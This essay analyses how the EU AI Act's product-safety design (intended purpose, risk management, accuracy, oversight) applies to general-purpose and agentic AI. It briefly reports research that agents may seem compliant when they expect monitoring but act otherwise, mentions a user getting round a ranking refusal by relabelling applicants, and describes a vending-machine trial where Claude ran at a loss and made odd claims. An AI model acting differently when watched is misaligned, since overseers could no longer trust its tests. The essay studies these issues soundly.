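# Does the EU AI Act's product-safety framework suit general-purpose and agentic AI?

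## How EU product-safety law works and how the AI Act uses it

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it directly binds companies and authorities in all 27 member states. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages over several years. Its two aims, set out in Article 1, are a well-functioning EU market that encourages the uptake of AI and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

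Most of the AI Act follows a pattern the EU has long used for lifts, toys and medical devices. The maker states what the product is for, checks it against legal requirements before sale, and answers to the authorities afterwards. This pattern suits software with one job, such as sorting job applications, but less obviously suits a chatbot that can draft a contract, write code and plan a holiday, or an AI agent that can also sign up for services, run code and book hotels. Lawyers and officials disagree about how well the pattern can apply to such systems, and their disagreement depends on the details of product-safety law.

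### The New Legislative Framework

The EU's common scheme of product-safety law is called the New Legislative Framework (NLF). It consists of general acts from 2008 and 2019, plus separate laws for particular kinds of product. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, by the American law professors Kaminski and Selbst, explains the framework's steps for readers new to it. A passenger lift is a good example of how the steps apply.

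The law on lifts sets "essential requirements", which state the result a maker must achieve but not how to achieve it. For instance, a lift must have devices that prevent the car from falling freely if the power or a component fails. Harmonised standards describe how to design and test such devices. These are technical documents that private European standards organisations write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The standards are voluntary, but makers who follow them have the benefit of a legal presumption that their lifts meet the requirements the standards cover. Other makers must prove compliance some other way. Most makers therefore treat the standards much as they would treat the law.

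Before a product is sold, a conformity assessment checks that it meets the requirements. For simpler products, the maker does this alone. For a lift, a notified body also takes part. This is an outside organisation, usually private, whose competence a national authority has examined. The maker then affixes the CE marking and may sell the lift anywhere in the EU.

No public official approves the lift at any point in this sequence. The NLF is based on the premise that the manufacturer is "best placed" to assess the product because it knows the design and production process in detail. Kaminski and Selbst, drawing on earlier work by Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, contrast this with medicines law, under which a public authority does its own assessment before a drug goes on sale.

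National market surveillance authorities check products already on the market. When they find one that is dangerous or breaks the rules, they can order the maker to fix it. They can also order a withdrawal, which stops more units from reaching buyers, or a recall, which takes back units already in use.

### How the Act applies the scheme to high-risk systems

The Act uses this machinery for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. There are two routes into that class, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain. (The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.)

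One route to high-risk status is through existing product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by a law listed in the Act's Annex I, or is itself such a product, and that law requires a third-party assessment. Software that keeps lift doors from closing on a passenger would qualify, because its purpose is to prevent injury. Software that only sends the nearest lift car has no safety function, so it would qualify only if its failure could endanger people or property. An AI safety component in a machine is still high-risk by this route, but most of the Act's provisions no longer apply to it directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made this change and obliges the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

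The other route does not require a physical product. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including sorting CVs, scoring exams and rating a person's creditworthiness. A provider may conclude that its listed system poses no significant risk, but it must document that conclusion and register the system in an EU database.

Two roles carry most of the duties. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses it in a professional capacity. For a high-risk system the provider must:

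- run a risk management process and control the quality of training and test data;
- keep technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- write instructions for the deployer and make human oversight possible;
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

These requirements are the Act's counterpart to the rule about falling lifts, but they are much vaguer. Data sets, for example, must be "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton" because its outer shell of procedures and fines is hard, but most of the content will come from standards that CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, have yet to finish.

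The conformity assessment covers the provider's quality management system, the technical documentation and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. For AI in a regulated product, the assessment follows the procedure in that product's own law. Providers of most Annex III systems do the assessment themselves, but providers of biometric systems may do so only if they have followed harmonised standards or an official substitute for them. After the assessment, the provider affixes the CE marking, as a lift manufacturer does.

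After that, the provider must keep the documentation for ten years and correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that no longer conforms. If the provider fails to act, a market surveillance authority can prohibit or recall the system. Fines for breaching these duties run up to €15 million or 3 per cent of annual turnover. Because a cloud service cannot be physically returned, the drafters adapted the definition of recall to include "disabling the use" of a system. The law firm Osborne Clarke sets out the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

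### What the Act adds to product safety

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, describes four levels of risk, one of which is high risk. The level above it covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and the untargeted scraping of facial images. The ninth prohibition applies from 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Prohibitions differ from the rest of the scheme because no assessment or CE marking can make the practice lawful.

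The level below high-risk carries transparency duties. Chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, providers must mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. All other AI systems, which the European Commission estimated at 85 per cent of the total when it prepared the proposal, carry almost no duties under the Act. Under Recital 166 in the Act's preamble, general product-safety law serves as a safety net for AI in products outside the high-risk class.

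Product-safety law has traditionally protected life, health and property. The AI Act adds fundamental rights, the addition with the widest consequences, and so puts a hiring tool that discriminates in the same legal category as a lift door that injures someone. In *The EU AI Act*, the legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit (2025) argue that this combination can fail if it ignores the different structures of the two legal traditions. They organise their argument around three familiar problems of law and technology: technology moves faster than legislation, the way lawmakers frame a problem limits what they can do about it, and institutions carry old habits into new tasks. In another version of the paper, they compare the Act to a medley that may deliver too little of both product safety and the protection of fundamental rights.

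Kaminski and Selbst give examples of the mismatch. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but a court hearing a rights case normally asks whether someone violated the right, not how much harm followed. Relying on recalls means accepting that some harm will occur before anyone steps in. The Act requires outside assessment for much of the AI that threatens physical safety but allows self-assessment for most of the AI that threatens rights. Its enforcers may also be product inspectors by training. A draft Finnish law, for example, gave a leading role to the country's transport and communications agency. A person wronged by a high-risk system can complain to such an authority, but the Act gives them no right to sue the provider.

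A reasonable defence of this design is that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, its data protection law and other laws already give people rights and remedies, so the Act can concentrate on prevention. Kaminski and Selbst accept this as a partial justification. It answers the objection about the missing right to sue fairly well, but it does less to justify the assessment itself. The provider of a hiring tool must still decide, alone and before sale, how much risk of discrimination is acceptable, and no technical test can determine that. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, likewise trace uncertainty about certification to the extension of health-and-safety methods to fundamental rights and across many sectors at once.

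This objection applies even to AI systems with a single purpose. General-purpose AI adds another difficulty because the rights at stake change with each use.

### The separate layer for general-purpose models

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 attached duties to uses of AI. According to Kaminski and Selbst, it assumed that one actor develops a system, another uses it, and both have a particular purpose in mind. The purpose determines the level of risk, which in turn determines the duties.

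OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users and EU legislators were debating whether such systems needed their own rules. Work on general-purpose AI rules must have begun before the release, because national governments, acting through the Council, agreed on a text with some provisions on it just six days later, on 6 December 2022. But the European Parliament's version of June 2023 was the first to take full account of the new systems, and their treatment became one of the most contested points in the talks between the institutions. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council followed in May.

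The negotiators added a layer of rules for general-purpose AI models (GPAI models) to the Act and left the rules for high-risk systems in place. Kaminski and Selbst describe this layer as a departure from the product-safety framework, and the differences are substantial. Its duties apply to a model regardless of how it is later used. GPAI models undergo no conformity assessment. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises the rules for these models, whereas the NLF would leave supervision to national authorities.

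The layer places modest duties on providers of ordinary GPAI models. They must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", have further duties.

### Models, systems and agents

The Act thus regulates two kinds of object, and the vocabulary needs some care.

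An **AI system** is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A **GPAI model** is a model that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many systems. A model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A **GPAI system** is an AI system based on a GPAI model that can serve a variety of purposes.

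The Act does not define the term **AI agent**. It usually means an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings with limited human supervision.

One product can be all of these. Suppose a company trains a large language model and sells an office assistant built on it. The language model is a GPAI model. With a chat window and a connection to the customer's email and calendar, it becomes part of an AI system, which is a GPAI system because customers can use it for almost any office task. If a customer tells the assistant to organise a conference, and it searches for venues, compares prices, writes to hotels and books rooms without anyone approving each step, it is also working as an AI agent.

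The duties accumulate in the same way. The company must document the model and have a copyright policy for it. It must also meet transparency duties for the system, including towards people who deal with the assistant directly. If a manager uses the assistant to rank job applicants, which Annex III covers, the high-risk rules may apply too, even though the company thought of the product as an office assistant. Whether they do depends mainly on the system's "intended purpose", which is the use the provider says it is meant for.

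The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that an agent will typically contain a GPAI model and count as an AI system, and that the Act's existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents". The bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people apply to agents, as do the transparency duties and, where an agent qualifies as high-risk, the high-risk requirements. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also count towards a finding of systemic risk. Commission officials call these views "only preliminary".

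*AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave a similar answer in April 2026, saying that the Act covers agents "mainly" as GPAI systems. MLex's follow-up report, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, covers whether agents always qualify as AI systems. The Digital Omnibus does not settle how the Act applies to agents. Its binding text mentions "Agentic AI" once, without defining it, under "other emerging AI technologies" in a list of codes for notified bodies.

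There seems to be little doubt that modern agents fall within the AI Act's scope, since its definition of an AI system depends on autonomy and inference, and it is hard to think of a modern agent that lacks either. Applying the Act's rules to agents is harder, because the drafters wrote them with other systems in mind.

### When the rules apply

The main dates, after the changes of 2026, are these:

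- **2 February 2025:** the first eight prohibitions.
- **2 August 2025:** duties for providers of GPAI models.
- **2 August 2026:** enforcement of those duties by the Commission, and most transparency duties.
- **2 December 2027:** high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III.
- **2 August 2028:** high-risk duties for AI in the products of Annex I.

The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Union postponed them, chiefly because neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready. These rules copy product-safety law more closely than any other part of the Act. Because they do not yet bind anyone, arguments about how well they suit agents rest on the text, draft guidance and experience with other products.

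That experience comes from products such as lifts. A lift's maker can write down its purpose, and engineers know the main ways it can fail and can test for them before anyone uses it. Unless someone rebuilds it, it will be much the same in ten years. One company takes responsibility for it, it endangers hardly anyone before it leaves the factory, and an inspector who finds a fault can have it shut down. Each of these points is open to doubt for an agent built on a GPAI model. Which of them must hold for the scheme to work?

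## Intended purpose: when a system that can do anything counts as high-risk

Like every check on a lift, the AI Act's checks depend on the maker's statement of what the product is for. That statement is hard to write for an agent that will attempt almost any office task, and the provider's wording may determine whether the Act's main duties apply at all.

### What the term covers

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends for it, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider's instructions for use, sales materials, statements and technical documentation establish that use, and its private intentions do not count. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act shows that legislators left this definition unchanged in 2026, although they rewrote the definition of a safety component.

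A system's intended purpose is separate from what customers do with it and from what it could do. The provider has to classify the system before the first sale, so it can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, for example, software that evaluates tenders is not high-risk merely because it could in theory assess a bid from a self-employed person, as long as it does not in practice end up selecting or rejecting the person instead of the bid.

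A product's capabilities determine whether it is a GPAI system, while the purpose its provider states determines whether it is high-risk under Annex III. Most of the trouble with general agents comes from applying both definitions to the same product.

The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Such misuse cannot make a system high-risk. It becomes relevant only once a system is already high-risk and its provider has to assess the risks. So even if a provider can predict that customers will use its agent for hiring, that use can make the agent high-risk only if hiring is part of the intended purpose.

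### The two routes and the exemption

Both routes to high-risk status refer to purpose, but they depend on it to different degrees. For AI in regulated products, the European Union's Digital Omnibus ties the definition of a safety component more closely to the provider's stated purpose. A component has a safety function if its purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Under the alternative test, a component qualifies if its failure would be dangerous, regardless of how the provider describes it.

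Annex III has no such alternative. According to the European Commission, the "only relevant determinant" is whether the intended purpose includes one of the listed uses. Human review of every output does not change the classification, because it does not change what the system is for. A high degree of autonomy does not change the classification either. The Act makes autonomy one of the factors the Commission must weigh when it considers adding a use to the list, but a provider has no reason to consider it when classifying its own agent.

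A system with a listed purpose can still escape under Article 6(3) if it is intended to do one of four modest things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a human has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that comes later.

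The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. In its hiring examples, software can qualify for the exemption if it files the contents of CVs in a searchable database, checks a lawyer's bar membership or proposes interview slots, but not if it scores applicants or labels documents as "useful" and "less useful". Systems that profile people cannot qualify either. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or performance at work.

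The exemption for procedural tasks does little for a general agent, because it depends on what the system is intended to do. Nobody sells a general agent only for procedural tasks, even though they may make up most of its work.

### Does the provider's wording decide everything?

Critics of purpose-based classification can put their case as a short argument:

1. A system's status under Annex III depends on the purpose its provider states.
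2. The purpose of a general agent is to do whatever the user asks.
3. So the provider's wording decides whether the Act's main duties apply.

The statement about Annex III is correct, but it does not hold for the whole Act. The failure test for safety components is one exception, and the new prohibition on generating non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material is another. Osborne Clarke's text shows that the prohibition covers systems intended for that purpose and also systems for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose providers have not taken adequate measures to prevent it. Legislators can therefore write a test that does not depend only on the stated purpose. In the same regulation, they added the failure test to Article 6 for AI in regulated products, but nothing comparable for the uses in Annex III.

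An agent whose purpose is described as "whatever the user asks" is harder to classify, because the description supports two opposite results. The purpose might include every use, including hiring, which would make the agent high-risk. Or it might be too vague to have a "specific context", in which case it includes no listed use and the agent is not high-risk. The definition's wording somewhat favours the narrower reading. The Act's aim favours the broader one, since otherwise a company that openly sells a hiring tool would bear all the duties, while a company that sells a more capable product without mentioning hiring would bear none.

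Providers of general-purpose systems also usually suggest specific uses for them, through sample prompts, templates, customer stories and connections to other software. A ready-made template for screening job candidates is evidence of intended purpose under Article 3(12), regardless of the terms of service.

The provider's wording does decide whether a system is high-risk under Annex III, but all of that wording counts, including marketing material. How to treat a provider that describes its product only in general terms remains an open question.

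### The Commission's draft rule

In its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, the European Commission judges a system's intended purpose by reading the provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, sales materials and technical documentation together. If these present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, its purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", particularly where its capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

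A provider cannot rely on a disclaimer to exclude uses that its examples or product positioning promote. It should state any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all its materials.

Foreseeability now helps to establish the intended purpose, yet the same guidelines repeat that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside it. The two statements can be reconciled if a predictable use counts as part of the purpose unless the provider has excluded it, in which case it counts as misuse. But the legal outcome would then depend heavily on a few paragraphs of contract and marketing text. The tender example also fits this reading, presumably because tender software has a definite purpose of its own and a general assistant does not.

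The draft also covers tasks split across several systems. Suppose one agent extracts facts from CVs, another looks up the candidates online and a third writes the comparison. Each step might look procedural on its own. But if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, the European Commission would treat them as a single AI system, and the parts would lose any exemption they might have had separately. The draft expressly applies this to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. A component keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the decision.

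This closes an obvious loophole, but the drafting is inconsistent. A later paragraph denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without requiring a shared high-risk purpose. Read literally, it would deny the exemption to a calendar tool that an agent uses to book interviews. The paragraph also refers back to an unrelated passage about natural persons, so it may be left over from an earlier version.

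A bigger gap is that the draft does not explain whose intention counts when nobody planned the combination of components. The draft refers to components "configured as intended to be used" for a listed purpose, which suggests that a company put them together with that purpose in mind. But an agent may pick its tools in the middle of a task, including tools from companies its provider has never dealt with.

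No final version of the guidelines appears to exist as of early December 2026. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, and the Commission published even the draft more than three months after that date. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, an information page for companies, still describes the text as a draft and gives 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a post on a software vendor's blog, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The Commission will at least have to bring the part on safety components into line with the Digital Omnibus, which legislators signed in July. The discussion of general-purpose systems below is based on the May draft.

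### One request under three sets of terms

An office agent might have access to a customer's email, files and web browser. A manager has 140 applications for a sales job in a shared mailbox and asks the agent for the ten best. The agent opens the attachments, compares each CV with the job advertisement, looks up some applicants on professional networking sites, and returns a ranked list with a one-sentence explanation for each name.

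The task is plainly listed in Annex III, which covers systems intended to analyse and filter job applications and to evaluate candidates. The European Commission considers it enough that the output appreciably influences the decision, so the task is covered even if the manager makes the final choice. The exemption does not apply either. A ranking evaluates each case specifically, so it is not a merely preparatory task, and judging from personal data how well people would do a job is profiling. If the manager had asked the agent only to acknowledge the applications and schedule interviews, the Commission's examples suggest that a system built for that work would be exempt.

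But the provider had to classify the agent long before the manager typed anything, and the classification depends on what the provider had published by then.

**The provider never mentions recruitment.** It advertises an agent "for all your office work". Under the draft, the agent is high-risk because its provider presents it as broadly applicable and excludes no uses, and because anyone who gives an agent access to a company's mailbox can foresee that some customers will use it on job applications. It is high-risk for every customer, including those who never hire anyone. The provider could still argue in court that none of its documents specifies recruitment as a context of use, which is a respectable argument given the wording of Article 3(12).

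**The provider relies only on a disclaimer.** Clause 14 of the terms forbids "any high-risk use under the AI Act", but the website advertises help for every department, including human resources, and the template gallery includes a template for comparing candidates. This agent is also high-risk under the draft, and the provider has very little basis for disputing that because its own sales material specifies the use.

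The case would be closer if the provider used the same clause but its marketing promoted no particular use. The Commission's sentence about bare disclaimers covers providers whose presentation promotes the excluded uses, and this provider's would not. But the agent would probably still be high-risk, because a general prohibition in one clause is neither concrete nor repeated across the materials.

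**Technical blocks support the exclusion.** Here the terms, the website and the instructions all state that customers may not use the agent to screen, score or rank job applicants, and they do the same for the other listed uses. The template has gone. The agent refuses requests to rank applicants, a filter looks for attempts to get round the refusal, and the provider suspends accounts that keep trying. This agent is not high-risk under the draft. If the manager gets a shortlist anyway by describing the applicants as "suppliers", that is misuse outside the intended purpose, and the provider's classification stands. (The employer may then have taken on a provider's duties by changing the purpose, which is a question about responsibility along the supply chain.)

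The draft does not require the technical blocks. Its test is how the provider describes the system, so a provider that published the same exclusions everywhere but built no blocks would seem to get the same result. Blocks make the exclusions more believable, and they belong in the technical documentation, which is one of the sources used to determine intended purpose. But the draft sets no standard for how well they have to work, and a provider could reasonably question whether it needs them.

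### Too many systems, or too few?

Law firms that advise companies have mostly commented on how broad the draft is. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) concludes from the draft's examples that the Commission means to apply the high-risk rules broadly. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* lists general-purpose AI first among five principles that in some cases significantly widen those rules.

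One objection is that the draft would make nearly every general assistant high-risk by default, which fits poorly with the European Commission's own description of the list of high-risk uses as limited, targeted and exhaustive. Providers could also hardly apply the resulting requirements. They must choose data and run tests to suit the intended purpose, but a purpose that covers hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and asylum claims does not specify which population the data should represent or what error rate to aim for. The draft does not address this problem because it covers only classification and leaves compliance to later guidelines.

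The natural reply is that providers can avoid the duties by excluding the listed uses, and that a company that wants to sell to recruiters should carry the same burden as any other maker of hiring software. This is a good reply to concerns about the number of systems covered, because the default binds only providers that do not choose between these options.

Excluding high-risk uses has a drawback, though, and blocking them makes it worse. In the European Commission's examples, tools that help a jobseeker adapt a CV to a vacancy or rank vacancies for the jobseeker are not high-risk. A crude filter that stops the agent whenever it encounters a CV would disable both. To avoid this, the provider has to work out who is asking and on whose behalf, often from a single line of text, and then make similar distinctions in seven other areas.

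People who worry about job applicants have the opposite complaint. If consistent wording is enough, any provider with competent lawyers can keep a general agent out of the high-risk class while its customers still use it for hiring. An applicant the agent ranked 73rd would then have no assurance that anyone had tested it for recruitment bias or designed it so that a manager could sensibly check its ranking.

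As worded, Article 6(4) requires providers to document and register an exempted system only if Annex III covers it. A provider that has excluded every listed use will argue that its agent was never covered and that it therefore has nothing to register. Authorities looking for such agents would then have no list to start from.

Defenders of the draft can answer that a provider has to act on the exclusion, not just state it. The provider gives up the recruitment market, has to keep its sales staff and sample prompts consistent with its terms, and risks an authority disagreeing with its classification. Product law also routinely lets makers limit a product's purpose, so the maker of a kitchen scale, for example, does not have to get it approved for weighing out prescriptions.

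The comparison with the scale is only partly convincing, because physical design usually keeps a product's uses fairly close to its label. A pharmacist can see that a kitchen scale is the wrong instrument, and its display is too coarse for the job anyway. But an office agent whose terms forbid shortlisting will still produce a shortlist unless something stops it. That shortlist will look as professional as one from specialised software, and the manager may never have read the terms.

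The complaint about contracting out therefore seems the more serious of the two. A provider caught by the default can escape it by making a decision and sticking to it, but an applicant can't change the provider's wording and usually won't know it exists. The weakness is also quite specific, since the draft sets a test for whether an exclusion is consistent but not for whether it works.

The new prohibition on intimate images shows what a stricter test could look like. The recitals list refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the likelihood of the forbidden output. The recitals also take into account how a provider releases its system, since a provider that hosts its system can watch for misuse in ways that one publishing it for download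 cannot. The Commission could adopt that standard in its final guidelines and treat an exclusion as genuine only where reasonable safeguards support it. Providers could then fairly object that legislators wrote that condition into Article 5 but left it out of Article 6.

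## Foreseeable risk, accuracy and human oversight: whether agents can meet the requirements

Suppose the provider of the office agent decides to advertise it for ranking job applicants after all. The agent is now high-risk and, once the postponed rules apply, must meet the Act's technical requirements before the provider can sell it. The hardest requirements for agents to meet are those on risk management (Article 9), logging (Article 12), human oversight (Article 14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

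### Risk management

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system for its intended purpose. It must estimate those risks and the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, take account of what it learns from monitoring after sale, and adopt measures to address the risks. Before sale, it must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it set in advance.

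*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes how manufacturers in older sectors assess risk. They list the hazards, rate each one for severity and likelihood, and plot the ratings on a grid that shows which risks they must reduce. The likelihood ratings can be as rough as "unlikely", "possible" and "very likely".

The philosopher Federico Faroldi argues that this method cannot work for general agents. According to Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, it needs three things:

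1. a defined and stable purpose, which limits what the product might do;
2. a bounded set of foreseeable misuses;
3. probabilities and severities of harm that someone can estimate.

In Faroldi's view, a sufficiently general agent has none of them, and better data or more careful testing would not help because the problem follows from generality itself.

A provider could declare that its agent's purpose is "helping users", but nobody can derive a list of risks from that, and any narrower statement would misdescribe the product. Product law already covers other products with broad purposes. The maker of a power drill doesn't know what its customers will drill. The maker of an industrial robot arm may not know whether the arm will weld car doors or stack biscuit boxes, and EU machinery law leaves the final assessment to the company that builds the arm into a working machine. Both makers can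 still write a decent risk assessment, because the hazards (crushing, cutting, electric shock) stay much the same from job to job. A risk assessment needs a short list of hazards, and a narrow purpose is the usual way to get one. A general agent has no such list, because its hazards change with the task. Ranking applicants could lead to discrimination, for example, and tidying a database could destroy it. The premise about purpose therefore holds, though for a slightly different reason from the one Faroldi gives.

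The premise about misuse is weaker. Faroldi contrasts a coffee machine, whose few misuses an engineer can list, with a coding agent that can chain actions in sequences its developer never thought of. But Article 9 covers only *reasonably foreseeable* misuse, and only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it does not require a complete list. Recital 65 adds that dealing with foreseeable misuse should not require extra training of the system. Medicines law also allows for open-ended use. Regulators approve a drug for the conditions it was tested on, even though doctors may prescribe it for conditions that the approval does not cover.

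Some of Faroldi's examples are not misuse in the Act's sense. If an agent wipes a database while carrying out an ordinary instruction, its user has not misused it. That risk arises from the agent's intended purpose, which matters because the clause in Article 9 that requires countermeasures refers only to risks of that kind. The limit to foreseeable risks does disadvantage people who suffer unforeseen harms. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) object that Article 9 arguably does not deal adequately with harms from emergent behaviour that no provider anticipated.

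The premise about probabilities is the hardest to answer. Rough ratings are enough for the grid, and medicines regulators accept that rare side effects may come to light only after approval. But a drug does not act differently because it is in a trial, whereas Gardhouse and colleagues cite research indicating that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise. An agent also changes its surroundings. Faroldi points out that sending an email or starting a payment can alter both the likelihood and the size of later harms.

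Small error rates also add up over long tasks. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build agentic products, 19 of 35 participants described inaccuracy that gets worse as errors compound. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of error, a 50-step task has only about a 60 per cent chance of finishing without one (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). An agent that catches its own mistakes will do better, by an amount that depends on the task.

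### A risk measure for bounded agents

Faroldi does not give up on measurement. For an agent in a closed environment, such as a coding agent in an isolated workspace or a medical triage assistant that follows a fixed protocol, risk can be a property of the agent and its environment taken together. One version of the measure is the expected gap between the agent's performance and the best possible performance. The other is a probability-weighted sum of constraint violations, where the constraints are rules such as "use only permitted actions" or "do not deceive". In its simplest form:

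R = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here p is the probability that the agent breaks a given constraint during a task, and v is the seriousness of the violation.

Imagine an agent that only scores applications for warehouse jobs at one company. It can read one folder, write to one spreadsheet and send one standard email asking for a missing document. The provider runs it on 10,000 test applications. The numbers in this example are invented.

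| Constraint | Violations in 10,000 tests | Probability | Seriousness | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not reveal one applicant's data to another | 2 | 0.0002 | 50 | 0.01 |
| Do not change a score when only the name changes | 120 | 0.012 | 10 | 0.12 |
| Do not score an application with a missing document | 300 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.16** |

If the provider set a limit of 0.10 beforehand, the agent fails. The provider then removes names before scoring and repeats the tests. Violations of the name rule drop from 120 to 20, the total falls to 0.06, and the agent passes. This process closely resembles the threshold testing that Article 9 requires.

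Somebody still had to decide that a leak is five times as serious as a score that depends on a name, and that 0.10 is acceptable. Pouget and Zuhdi reported in 2024 that the standard setters at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set such thresholds for fundamental rights because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. Rare violations are also hard to rule out by testing. Even if 10,000 tests had produced no leaks, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95 per cent confidence), which would add 0.015 to the total.

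A provider filling in the same table for the general office agent could keep adding rows indefinitely, and the same act can belong in the table for one task but not for another. For example, sending someone's medical history to a stranger is a serious breach, unless the stranger is the doctor with whom the agent is booking an appointment. Constraints such as "do not deceive" apply to every task, but the probability that the agent violates them depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent leaks personal data in 2 out of 10,000 scheduling tasks and in 500 out of 10,000 tasks that involve unfamiliar websites. If web tasks make up 1 per cent of its work and scheduling the rest, it leaks data about 7 times in 10,000 tasks. If web tasks make up half, it leaks data 251 times. With more testing, the provider could estimate the two rates better, but it still would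 not know which mix of tasks its customers will have.

Other formal methods have the same difficulty. The method in *agent-risk* (2026) can produce a number only after someone specifies how the agent runs, which consequences count, what evaluators can observe and which replacements are admissible. *AURA* (2025) scores each action in its context instead of scoring the product. That suits a general agent better, since the context is known once the agent is at work, but a score that depends on the context of use cannot serve as an assessment before sale. Faroldi goes outside product law and proposes that general agents should be able to treat legal norms as reasons for action, much as people do.

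### Accuracy and robustness

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. Accuracy is fairly simple to measure for image recognition software, because testers can compare its answers with labelled pictures.

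Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt doubt that "accuracy" means much for many agents. They give the example of an agent that allocates limited housing assistance while balancing efficiency, equity and local policy priorities. There is no single correct allocation, so testers have nothing to compare the agent's answers with. The consistency requirement does not help much, since testers usually measure consistency as variation in accuracy or robustness over time.

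The example is a good one, but it shows less about agents than it seems to, because there would be no correct answer for those families even if the authority used a points formula on paper. Much of the agent's work can be judged right or wrong, including whether it read a household's income correctly, applied the legal eligibility limit and treated two families in the same position alike. A provider could declare an accuracy level for each of these tasks. The housing authority ought to settle the remaining choices, such as between a large family in a damp flat and a pensioner facing eviction, in its own rules before any software applies them.

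Uneven performance is a more serious problem for Article 15, because it makes test results a poor guide to performance outside the test. Gardhouse and colleagues describe two trials that the AI company Anthropic ran in 2025. In the first, reported in June 2025, Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office vending machine for about a month, choosing stock, setting prices and managing inventory with the aim of making a profit. It found suppliers for the specialty drinks that employees wanted. But it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and finished the month at a loss. At one point it offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When told that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

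Anthropic repeated the trial with newer models, better oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO". By December 2025 the shop in Anthropic's offices was doing much better. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, however, the same system gave away a PlayStation 5, ordered live fish and lost more than $1,000.

These demonstrations covered only two workplaces, and the journalists had good reason to test the agent's limits, so the results do not give a failure rate. But the difference between the two offices fits Faroldi's idea that risk is a property of an agent and its environment together, since good results among Anthropic's staff were a poor guide to what would happen among reporters.

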